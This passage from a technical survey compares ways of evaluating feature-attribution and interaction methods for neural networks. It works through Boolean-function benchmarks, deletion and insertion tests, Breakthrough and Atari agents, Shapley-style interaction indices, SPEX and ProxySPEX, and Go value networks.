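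This may have happened in the no-check class. There, Guided Grad-CAM on the first layer has an average Chebyshev distance of 1.0044 and no value for correlation, which is undefined when every square has the same score. We would expect both results if the method often returned blank maps. Mücke and Pfahler conclude that Guided Grad-CAM was the closest to their masks overall, but this is hard to trust because the distances they used favour blank maps.

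### Rules for the data and behaviour of the model

An explanation is supposed to describe the model, and even an accurate model may not use the inputs marked by a mask that follows from the task's rules. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, warns that a model trained on synthetic data may not rely on the inputs that generated the labels. It therefore uses data for which, according to its theorem, any accurate model must follow the reference. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead pairs each dataset with a handcrafted model, so researchers know how the model combines its inputs.

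The correct score can depend on whether the reference is the data or the model. Suppose one input is a signal plus noise, and a second input is the noise alone. A good model subtracts the second from the first, although the second input by itself carries no information about the signal. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) calls an input like the second a suppressor and describes methods that give importance to such inputs as undesirable. If the reference is the model's behaviour, however, the second input should receive credit because the model uses it.

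In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) base the reference answer on the model's behaviour. They build images, tables and time series from separate parts, remove one part at a time, and define its true importance as the model's output before the removal minus the output after it. This avoids a mismatch between the rules and the model. But the formula is the occlusion score, so the test is circular in the same way as the checkmate mask. For a model that computes OR with all inputs present, the reference importance of every input would be 0, and a method would lose points for giving credit to any of them.

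### Boolean functions

Boolean functions allow a finer test because researchers can change the type of interaction while keeping everything else the same. Tritscher, Ring and colleagues (2020) tested eight explanation methods this way in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*. Their datasets contain all 4,096 combinations of 12 on/off inputs and list the relevant inputs for each combination, according to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* page. In the XOR dataset, for example, only the first two inputs affect the output, so a good explanation should rank them above the other ten.

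*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the University of Würzburg's overview of the results, reports that many of the methods failed on XOR. They did better on simpler functions such as AND and OR, but their accuracy fell steadily as the functions became more complex. Mücke and Pfahler describe the functions as randomly generated, but a later replication describes them as hand-crafted.

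Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) ran that replication in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*. They trained networks to 100% accuracy on each function and counted how often a method's highest-ranked inputs were exactly the relevant ones. The last column is for a function that is true only when two separate XORs are both true.

| Method | AND | OR | XOR | Two XORs joined by AND |
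|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradients | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Shapley values | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline input backwards through the network, and B-ReX is the researchers' own method. KernelSHAP and the method in the row above it both estimate Shapley values, yet one is right 88% of the time on AND and the other 7%. The difference must come from how they make the estimates, and the researchers ran the existing methods at their default settings. A poor result for KernelSHAP in this table therefore doesn't show that Shapley values themselves give poor explanations.

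The better estimate also became less accurate as the formulas grew. Its accuracy fell from 0.70 with three variables to 0.49 with ten on a nested formula of ANDs and ORs, and from 0.40 to 0.15 on one that alternates XOR and AND.

Part of the difficulty with XOR can come from the replacement rule. Suppose both inputs of an XOR are 1, so the output is 0. If removed inputs become 0, keeping either input alone gives an output of 1. Each input then raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0, the same as for the ten irrelevant inputs. If a coin toss sets the removed inputs instead, each of the two has a Shapley value of −1/4, which distinguishes it from the irrelevant inputs. An exact calculation would therefore fail the test under the first rule and pass it under the second.

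### Responsibility as the reference

Tritscher and colleagues count an input as relevant if changing it would change the result of the operation it feeds into. In "true AND false", only the false input is relevant. In "true OR true", changing either input alone has no effect, so neither is relevant. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object that both inputs matter, and the same objection applies to the two guards of h7.

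Their alternative is the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. To find it for an input, look for the smallest set of other inputs that we would have to change before this input became decisive. If that set has k members, the responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

When all three inputs are 1, changing any one input of an AND changes the output, so k is 0 and each input's responsibility is 1. For OR, the other two inputs must change first, so k is 2 and the responsibility is 1/3. For parity, the responsibility is 1, as with AND. Redundant inputs therefore have nonzero responsibility, whereas their occlusion scores are zero, but responsibility still does not distinguish AND from parity.

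The researchers generated ten random formulas for each size from three to ten variables and compared each method's scores with the responsibilities. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. These are the averages with ten variables:

| Method | Only AND and OR | NOT and XOR allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
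| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradients | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX wins by a clear margin, but it works by searching for approximate responsibilities, so its lead shows that it estimates the reference well, as occlusion's lead on checkmate did. Someone who wanted shares that add up to the output would use a different reference, and exact Shapley values would win by definition.

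The divergence also discards some of what responsibility measures. It compares distributions, so each list of scores has to be scaled to add up to 1. After scaling, the responsibilities for AND, OR and parity are all 1/3 per input, so a method can get a perfect score on all three functions without distinguishing between them. The benchmark tests only whether a method finds the relevant inputs and gives them the right relative weights.

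### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often have no reference, so they test an explanation by following its ranking. In a deletion test, they start with the complete input and remove the highest-scoring parts first, which should make the output fall quickly if the ranking is good. In an insertion test, they start with everything removed and restore the highest-scoring parts first, which should make the output rise quickly. They usually summarise each test by the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. The Connect Four tournament was an insertion test with a single step, because the masker revealed the highest-scoring half of the colours at once.

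AND and OR illustrate how much the order matters. In this example, six inputs all equal 1, and only the first three affect the output. Ranking A (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) places all three relevant inputs at the top. Ranking B (1, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3) places one at the top and the other two at the bottom. The table gives the number of steps before the output changes.

| Test | AND, ranking A | AND, ranking B | OR, ranking A | OR, ranking B |
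|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Insertion | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

With AND, ranking B gets a perfect score on the deletion test, because removing one relevant input is enough to turn the output off. Only the insertion test shows that B puts two relevant inputs last. With OR, B gets a perfect score on the insertion test, because one relevant input is enough to turn the output on, and only the deletion test shows the problem. For parity, neither test distinguishes the rankings. In both cases the output changes at the first step, and the areas under the curves are equal.

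For this OR, occlusion scores all six inputs 0, so the order of removal is arbitrary. The deletion test then takes 5.25 steps on average to turn the output off, compared with 3 for Shapley values, which rank the relevant inputs first. The gap is smaller on the insertion test, where the averages are 1.75 steps and 1. A researcher who used only AND-like cases would find no difference between the two methods.

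In another test, we reverse the order, removing the lowest-scoring parts first, and count the removals until the output changes. Suppose the mate with two guards also has four pieces that play no part in it. If we follow the Shapley values, we remove the four idle pieces first and then the guards, so the mate fails at the sixth removal. Occlusion scores the guards and the idle pieces equally, so we may remove both guards early, and the mate fails after 4.7 removals on average.

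### Breakthrough

In Breakthrough, a game in which each player tries to get one piece across the board, researchers can test a ranking by removing a piece and playing on. *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2022) uses a small board with five columns and six rows. Pieces move one square forward, straight or diagonally, and can capture only diagonally. The game has no kings, checks or draws, so removing a piece usually leaves a valid position.

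*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) reprints the study and adds results. The agent learned by playing 630,000 games against itself, using a neural network and a search like those of the chess program AlphaZero. Pálsson and Björnsson have no formal measure of its strength, but they say it beats every human it has played. They explained only the network's estimate of who is winning, using seven methods.

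The first test used 10,000 positions in nine groups, from clearly lost to clearly won for the player to move. The agent played each position to the end against itself, once unchanged and once without the piece that a method ranked highest. Pálsson's thesis also gives the results of removing the lowest-ranked piece. Each group has equal weight in the table's average.

| Method | Games won without the highest-ranked piece | Games won without the lowest-ranked piece |
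|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 32% | 47% |
| LIME | 33% | 53% |
| Shapley value sampling | 33% | 54% |
| DeepLIFT | 33% | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 34% | 46% |
| Gradient Shap | 34% | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 44% | 51% |

With nothing removed, the player won 50% of the games. Occlusion had the largest effect on the first measure, as expected from a method that looks for the single most damaging removal. But its lead over Shapley value sampling was about one percentage point, which chance could easily produce with 10,000 games. All the methods except gradient times input did about equally well at finding a piece that the player needed.

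They differed more at the bottom of the ranking. Removing the piece that Shapley value sampling ranked lowest raised the player's share of wins by more than four points. Pálsson suggests that this may help the player avoid zugzwang, where every available move makes the position worse. Alternatively, some of these pieces may have been in the way, since a piece cannot move straight ahead into an occupied square.

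Removing the piece that occlusion ranked lowest lost the player three points. Redundancy between pieces can't explain this loss, because only one piece was removed. Occlusion ranks a piece low when removing it does little to lower the network's evaluation, so the network probably overrates some of the altered positions.

For the next test, the researchers took positions in which the player to move was a slight favourite. They removed the player's pieces one at a time, starting with those each method ranked least important, and recorded how often the player still won. LIME and Shapley value sampling kept the win rate up longest, while occlusion and gradient times input did notably worse. This result is expected from the arithmetic if pieces often do the same job. Occlusion can identify one piece that is safe to remove, but it may rank two interchangeable defenders near the bottom because losing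 either one alone changes little.

One of the study's positions appears to contain this kind of redundancy. White is to move and can win with the pieces on d4 and c3. Without Black's piece on b4, White would have other ways to win too. Shapley value sampling and LIME give the b4 piece much more importance than occlusion does. White is already winning, so removing only that piece probably changes the evaluation very little.

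The last comparison concerned the piece that would eventually reach the far row, as scored four single moves before the end of the game. LIME and Shapley value sampling gave this piece high scores, and occlusion gave it the lowest. Redundancy could again explain the low occlusion score if a second piece was also about to break through.

However, a method could do well in this test just by giving high scores to advanced pieces, because a piece that is about to win is nearly always far advanced. When the researchers trained a separate model to predict each piece's score from its features, the piece's row was the most informative feature for all three methods they show. A rule that ranked pieces by row would do well without using the network, and it would be a useful baseline for the other tests too.

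Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that LIME and Shapley value sampling performed best overall, and they credit the methods' ability to capture interactions. The gradual removals support this conclusion most directly. However, these tests measure which pieces matter for the rest of the game, in which the agent searches before every move, while the explanations concern a single evaluation by the network. A method could describe that evaluation accurately and still score badly on the tests if the evaluation was wrong.

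### Atari, where the replacement decides the winner

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran insertion tests on agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. They left out deletion tests because they thought deletion was too similar to how removal methods compute their scores. For 1,000 states of each game, they replaced every pixel on the screen, then restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, in order of importance.

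They varied two things about the test. Either black or random values filled the missing pixels. The output was either the predicted future reward for the chosen action or that action's advantage, meaning its predicted reward minus the average over all actions. The first output mostly reflects how good the situation is, and the second reflects why the agent prefers this action. These are the average areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

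| Map | Reward, black | Reward, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches is far ahead when the test also uses black, but does worse than random scores when the test uses random values. Occlusion with grey patches does the reverse. A method therefore scores better when it shares the test's replacement rule, and a paper that tested with only one rule could make either version look excellent or useless, depending on the rule.

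The results also support separating evaluations from moves. With matching replacements, occlusion is best for the predicted reward and SARFA is best for the advantage. In the inspected Pac-Man states, SARFA never highlighted the score display, while all the other methods often did. The score helps predict future reward, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

These rankings used tuned versions of each method. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and selected among them by performance on the same kind of insertion test, so a method at its default settings may do worse. They conclude that no single map shows which region mattered most in general, and advise researchers to settle on a more specific question before choosing a method.

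They also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. This check needs no reference or ranking. Randomising the output layer destroys the basis for the agent's choices, so a map of those choices should change a great deal. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, which uses the outputs for all actions, changed relatively little. Covering parts of the screen with black instead of blurring them made almost no difference, but using only the chosen action's output made the maps far more sensitive to the weights. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong part of the screen.

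## Scores for pairs and larger groups of inputs

A score for a pair of pieces can show directly that both do the same job, which single-input scores can hide. Harsanyi dividends give every group a score, but a position with 30 pieces has more than a billion groups. Most methods therefore report scores only for groups up to a maximum size, often two or three. These methods also need a rule for handling the interactions of larger groups, and the choice of rule affects all the scores they report.

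### Three indices for pairs

Let D(T) be the four-term interaction between i and j when a set T of other inputs is present:

D(T) = v(T, i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index averages D(T) over random orders of the inputs. It joins i and j into one block, and T is whatever comes before the block. In terms of dividends, the score of any group S is

sum over all sets T containing S of I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

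For a single input, this is the ordinary Shapley value.

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley-Taylor index, which keeps i and j separate in the random order and takes T to be the set of inputs that come before both. If the maximum order is two, a single input's score is the amount it adds alone. In general, the score of a group smaller than the maximum order k is just its own dividend, and the dividend of any group larger than k is divided equally among its subgroups of size k.

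Shapley values are the solution to a weighted linear fit. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends this fit by adding a term for every group of inputs up to the maximum order. The extended fit matches v(∅) and v(N) exactly and minimizes the weighted squared error on all other sets. With three inputs, those other sets all have equal weight.

With three inputs and a maximum order of two, only the third input can be in T. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap weight D equally whether the third input is absent or present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives D a weight of 2/3 when the third input is absent and 1/3 when it is present, because the third input comes before both others in a third of the orders. The tables also include a function that outputs 1 when at least two of the three inputs are present.

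| Pair scores | D, third input absent | D, third input present | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| OR | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| Parity | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |
| At least two | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

| Single scores | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 |
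| OR | 1/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Parity | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| At least two | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The Shapley interaction index separates AND from OR, which ordinary Shapley values can't do. But for parity it is zero for every pair, because a pair's interaction is −2 or +2 depending on the third input, and these average out. The Shapley-Taylor index gives parity the same scores as OR, and "at least two" the same scores as AND. Faith-Shap gives both parity and "at least two" the same scores as a function in which each input adds 1/3.

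An index whose maximum order is below the true order can therefore miss an interaction or show the wrong kind. Raising the maximum order to three solves the problem here, because the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores then equal the dividends. However, nobody knows the true order in advance for a real position.

### What each index keeps and gives up

All three indices give interchangeable inputs equal scores, give no interactions to an input that never affects the output, and add up correctly when value functions are added. They differ in the following properties:

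| Property | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) | no | yes | yes |
| A pair's score is the change in one input's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present | yes | no | no |
| A pure AND gives nothing to its subgroups below the maximum order | no | yes | no |
| The scores are the best weighted fit to v | no | no | yes |

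Having scores that add up to the change in output matters more as groups grow. For an AND of ten inputs, the Shapley interaction index gives each of the 45 pairs a score of 1/9, for a total of 5, although the output rises by only 1. The Shapley-Taylor scores for the same pairs add up to 1.

If the output depends only on how many of the n inputs are present, the Shapley interaction score of a pair is an input's occlusion score minus its effect when added alone, all divided by n − 1. The effects of adding inputs between the first and the last cancel out. This is why Dhamdhere and colleagues find a score of zero for every pair in a majority vote, even though that function consists entirely of interaction.

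Tsai and colleagues give an example that counts against the Shapley-Taylor index. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and each pair subtracts 0.2 because the two may not cooperate. With all eleven present, the total is 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. One person alone produces nothing, so the index gives each person a score of 0, and the pair scores must then be 0 as well. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

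Faith-Shap's single scores can also be misleading. It gives each input of AND a score of −1/6, although adding an input alone never lowers the output. The negative scores offset pair scores that are too high for sets of two inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Shapley interaction index for a similar reason, using the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃. They estimate each input's own effect by subtracting half of its pair scores from its Shapley value. They report the result as 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6, which is negative if c is greater than 6. Faith-Shap's single scores for this function are also 1 − c/6, so the criticism applies to it too.

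Shapley-Taylor is the better choice for measuring what an input does alone, and Faith-Shap is better for approximating the output across many sets. For finding out whether two pieces interact in the current position, computing D with all the other pieces present is more direct than using either index, and it takes only four evaluations.

### Archipelago

Tsang and colleagues propose a method called Archipelago that detects interactions in one step and scores groups in another. To detect whether i and j interact, it calculates D twice, once with all the other inputs present and once with all of them removed. It squares both values and averages them. For inputs that are either on or off, the strength of the interaction is

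½ × (D with all others present)² + ½ × (D with all others removed)²

Squaring prevents the cancellation that made the Shapley interaction index zero for parity. Each pair has a strength of 1/2 for AND and OR, and 4 for parity.

Archipelago then merges any interacting pairs that share an input. If a rook interacts with a bishop and the bishop interacts with a pawn, all three form one group, even if the rook and the pawn don't interact. The groups never overlap, and any input without an interaction forms its own group. The score for a group S is v(S) − v(∅), which is what the group adds when all other inputs are missing.

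These scores are easier to read than interaction indices. In the film review containing "bad" and "awful", the pair gets a negative score because together they make the review more negative. The Shapley-Taylor index would give the pair a positive score because the words are partly redundant.

Merging also discards information. AND, OR and parity each produce one group of three inputs with a score of 1, so the output shows that the inputs interact but not how. In chess, a chain of interacting pairs could join most of the board into one group, whose score would be close to the evaluation of the whole position. Keeping only the strongest pairs would give smaller groups, but they would depend on the cut-off.

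Checking only two contexts can also miss an interaction completely. Suppose the output is 1 when at least three of five inputs are present, and 0 otherwise. For any pair, the output is 1 when the other three inputs are all present and 0 when they are all absent, regardless of which members of the pair are present. Archipelago would therefore find no interactions and give each input a score of 0, although the output rises from 0 with no inputs present to 1 with all five.

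Tsang and colleagues rule out most such cases by assuming that mixtures of real and replaced inputs don't create interactions of their own among more than three inputs. That assumption is plausible when replacing words in a sentence with blanks, but less so in chess, where emptying a square can open a line for a rook.

Integrated Hessians measures interactions using second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input, so it needs model outputs at points between "bishop absent" and "bishop present". Archipelago needs outputs only at those two endpoints. It also works for ReLU networks, and Tsang and colleagues say Integrated Hessians does not.

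### The cost of scoring groups

Computing exact dividends for every group among n inputs requires 2ⁿ masks. Computing them only for groups of up to k inputs requires just the masks for sets of at most k inputs. The table gives the computing time for the 30 chess pieces other than the kings, assuming the engine takes a tenth of a second per board, as in Spinnato's study.

| Largest group size | Groups of that size | Boards for all dividends up to that size | Time |
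|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 466 | 47 seconds |
| 3 | 4,060 | 4,526 | 7.5 minutes |
| 4 | 27,405 | 31,931 | 53 minutes |
| 5 | 142,506 | 174,437 | 4.8 hours |
| 30 | 1 | 1,073,741,824 | 3.4 years |

The number of groups peaks at about 155 million, for groups of size 15. Archipelago needs 466 boards in each of its two contexts, or 932 in total. The indices take more computation than the table shows because they average over boards of every size, though a random sample can approximate those averages.

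Language-model inputs are usually long, and a passage of 100 sentences has about 75 million groups of five. For long texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues first use Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words, then calculate interactions only among those. This can exclude a word that matters only in combination with others, because its individual score may be close to zero.

### How SPEX searches without listing every group

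*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that handles about 1,000 inputs. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identifies an interaction between the two words.

SPEX represents v with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. The coefficient of a group T is

F(T) = average over all masks S of (−1)^(number of members of T in S) × v(S)

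For any group except the empty one, this is half the difference between the average output when the mask keeps an even number of the group's members and the average when it keeps an odd number. The original output is a sum of the coefficients with the same signs:

v(S) = sum over all groups T of (−1)^(number of members of T in S) × F(T)

These are the coefficients for the three-input cases, with removed inputs set to 0:

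| Group | AND | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| each single input | −1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| each pair | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| all three | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/2 |

AND has one nonzero dividend and eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, while parity has seven nonzero dividends and two nonzero coefficients. Apart from their signs, the coefficients equal the dividends we obtained by replacing removed inputs with coin tosses. Kang and colleagues prefer the coefficients because small errors in v remain small in F. Converting coefficients into dividends multiplies each sum by 2^|S|, which magnifies the errors for large groups. An earlier algorithm by several of the same researchers searched for dividends directly and failed in practice because of these magnified errors.

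SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that these belong to small groups of inputs. It chooses masks that combine the coefficients into a manageable number of totals. To build the masks, it makes eight lists and puts each input on each list with probability 1/2. For each of the 256 possible selections of lists, the mask keeps the inputs that appear on an odd number of the selected lists.

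The Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many groups. Two groups contribute to the same total if, on each of the eight lists, both have an odd number of members or both have an even number. With 30 inputs, each total usually combines about four million coefficients. If almost all coefficients are near zero, many totals contain only one large coefficient and are approximately equal to it.

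SPEX still has to identify which group the large coefficient belongs to. It repeats the 256 runs with certain inputs flipped in every mask, so that each of those inputs is removed where it was kept and kept where it was removed. A group's coefficient changes sign if the flip includes an odd number of its members. If the group is a rook and a bishop, flipping either one reverses the sign, but flipping both, or only a pawn, does not.

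With 1,000 inputs, flipping them one at a time would identify the group but take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX chooses the flips with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications, and needs only 55 repetitions. The code can also correct some signs that noise has reversed. The basic decoding guarantee applies if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

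SPEX uses three independent sets of lists. When it identifies a group, it estimates the coefficient and subtracts it from the totals that contain it in all three sets. A total that contained two large coefficients may then contain only one, which SPEX can identify. It repeats this until it finds no more groups. The coefficients it has found form an approximation of v, from which simple formulas give dividends, Shapley values or any of the indices above.

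For 30 inputs, the standard settings use 3 sets of lists, 256 masks and 28 versions of each mask, for a total of 21,504 model calls. For about 1,000 to 2,000 inputs, they use 43,008 calls. The number of calls grows slowly with the number of inputs, but with 14 inputs or fewer, running every possible mask takes fewer calls.

### Results on text

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. On 10,000 new random masks, they measured how much of the variation in the model's output each approximation explained. Faith-Banzhaf in the table is a version of Faith-Shap that gives every mask equal weight.

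| Input | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | too costly |

SPEX does clearly better than a linear fit, so interactions account for a substantial part of these models' behaviour. But on short inputs, listing every group of up to three inputs works slightly better than SPEX, so SPEX is mainly useful when such a list would be too long. For the longest reviews, it found only about 82 coefficients on average, which left 29% of the variation unexplained.

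The masks in this test remove about half of the words or sentences. An approximation can therefore do well by predicting the model's response to badly damaged text, even if it is less accurate for the complete text. Shapley values often do worse on this test than predicting the average output every time, but they are not designed for it.

Annotators marked which sentences in HotpotQA were needed for each answer, and SPEX's most important groups overlapped with these sentences more than the groups from other indices did. In one passage of 128 sentences, its strongest group of three consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat list, so they don't test whether SPEX combines the sentences correctly. A method that returned only single sentences would get a perfect overlap score if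 annotators had marked each one.

An experiment with an altered trolley problem gives more direct evidence. The trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, and the last sentence adds that pulling it could cause physical strain. A small Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, even though that sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This confirmed that the sentence was lowering accuracy, but it did not confirm the particular interactions SPEX had found among its words.

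### Fewer model calls with ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by assuming that when a group of inputs has a large interaction coefficient, some of its subgroups usually do too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large coefficient as a triple, for example, some of the pairs and single words should also have large coefficients.

ProxySPEX runs the model on uniformly random masks instead of specially designed ones. It then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's outputs. These are small decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The trees take little compute to run and tend to capture an interaction by building on effects they already capture.

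ProxySPEX computes the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. Suppose a node splits on whether input i is present, and a group T has coefficient L(T) in the "absent" branch and R(T) in the "present" branch. At that node, T then has a coefficient of (L(T) + R(T))/2, and T with i added has a coefficient of (L(T) − R(T))/2. For a tree that computes AND of two inputs, the coefficients are 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for each single input and 1/4 for the pair. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest; about 200 are usually enough. It can then refit them to the original outputs if that improves the predictions.

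For n inputs, Butler and colleagues use between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) masks. With 30 inputs, the upper end is about 1,180 masks, compared with 21,504 for SPEX at its standard settings. In their sentiment and image-captioning tests, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model calls. It was only about three times faster for the sentiment model and five times faster for the captioning model, because training the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's approximations were about 15% to 25% more accurate than a penalised linear fit. For the two question-answering tasks, Butler and colleagues name models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but describe a model with 3 billion in the appendix, so it is unclear which produced those results.

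The evidence for the assumption about subgroups is encouraging, but the test was somewhat lenient. Butler and colleagues took the groups with the largest coefficients and checked whether the groups formed by removing one input also had coefficients among the largest. On average, more than 80% did. But removing the only input from a group leaves the empty group, whose coefficient is the constant term, so single inputs pass easily if that term is large. They also used SPEX approximations that explained more than 90% of the variation, which favours inputs where SPEX works well. Stricter measures in the appendix still support the assumption, although the support from the strictest one weakens as the list of coefficients grows.

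### When the assumptions fail

SPEX can fail if too many coefficients are large, and even a simple rule can have many large coefficients. An AND of ten inputs has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. If they are spread over 256 totals, each total contains about four, so SPEX would rarely find one alone. A mating attack that needs ten particular pieces would have this form, even though a chess player could describe it in one sentence.

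ProxySPEX has trouble with the same attack for a different reason. About one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten pieces, so a sample of 1,180 masks would contain the complete attack about once, and trees can't learn a pattern from one example.

Parity is ideal for SPEX if the group is small, because it has only one nonzero coefficient besides the constant. It is difficult for ProxySPEX because splitting on any one input leaves the average output at 1/2 on both sides, so the split does not distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Butler and colleagues confirm the general problem by showing that boosted trees perform poorly on an artificial function made of ten groups of five inputs and no smaller groups.

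Neither paper tests a board game, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* notes that SPEX has been tried on only a few datasets. In chess, the random masks from both papers would remove about half the pieces, so a large coefficient may describe an interaction that has no effect in the current game.

With only 30 pieces, such an elaborate search may also be unnecessary. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that fitting every group up to a low order is feasible when the input is short enough. Removing every set of up to three pieces from the complete board takes 4,526 boards, about a fifth as many as SPEX uses, and doesn't assume sparsity. Every board keeps at least 27 pieces. This would reveal up to three pieces guarding the same square but miss a fourth.

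## Joint effects found in Go networks and formal languages

With only ten inputs, we can run the model on all 1,024 masks, so we don't need to search for interactions. Zhou and colleagues did this for the value network of KataGo, an open-source Go program that has beaten top human players. They had KataGo play itself to produce a position, chose five white and five black stones, and evaluated every board that results from removing any subset of the ten while leaving the other stones in place. These boards are at least legal, because removing stones only gives the remaining ones more room.

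### Splitting the output into ANDs and ORs

Because Harsanyi dividends describe an OR of ten stones as 1,023 separate ANDs, Zhou and colleagues add OR effects, which apply when at least one stone of a group is on the board. They divide the output for each board into two parts:

v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S)

The AND effects are the dividends of the AND part. The OR effects come from applying the same formula to the OR part, with present and removed stones exchanged and the sign reversed. The output for any board equals v(∅), plus the AND effect of every group whose stones are all present, plus the OR effect of every group with at least one stone present.

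This works however we divide the outputs, so the outputs alone can't tell us which effects are right. A three-input OR, for example, is equally well described by seven AND effects or by one OR effect. Zhou and colleagues choose the split with the smallest total effect size, ignoring signs. These are the totals for the three-input cases:

| Function | AND effects only | OR effects only | Half the output to each | Smallest possible |
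|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| OR | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Parity | 13 | 13 | 13 | 7 |

AND and OR each have only one split with the smallest total, and it contains a single effect of 1. For parity, several splits tie at 7. In one of them, the AND of each pair has an effect of −1, the AND of all three inputs has an effect of 3, and the OR of all three has an effect of 1. In another, each single input has an effect of −1, and the AND and the OR of all three have effects of 2 each. Both splits reproduce parity exactly, and the penalty is no basis for choosing between them.

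An earlier paper from the same group, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), describes the dividend as the only faithful measure of such effects. Adding OR terms makes the description shorter, but the measure is then no longer unique.

If the errors in the outputs are independent and equally large, the typical error in a ten-stone effect is 32 times the error in one output. To allow for such errors, Zhou and colleagues include noise terms that can change each output by up to 0.38, enough to move White's winning probability from 50% to 59%. They set this limit at 1% of the average size of the largest effects before the split, so those effects averaged about 38. Since the outputs are log-odds, a single effect of 38 would make a win practically certain, so the raw effects must largely cancel one another.

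### Boards with unequal numbers of stones

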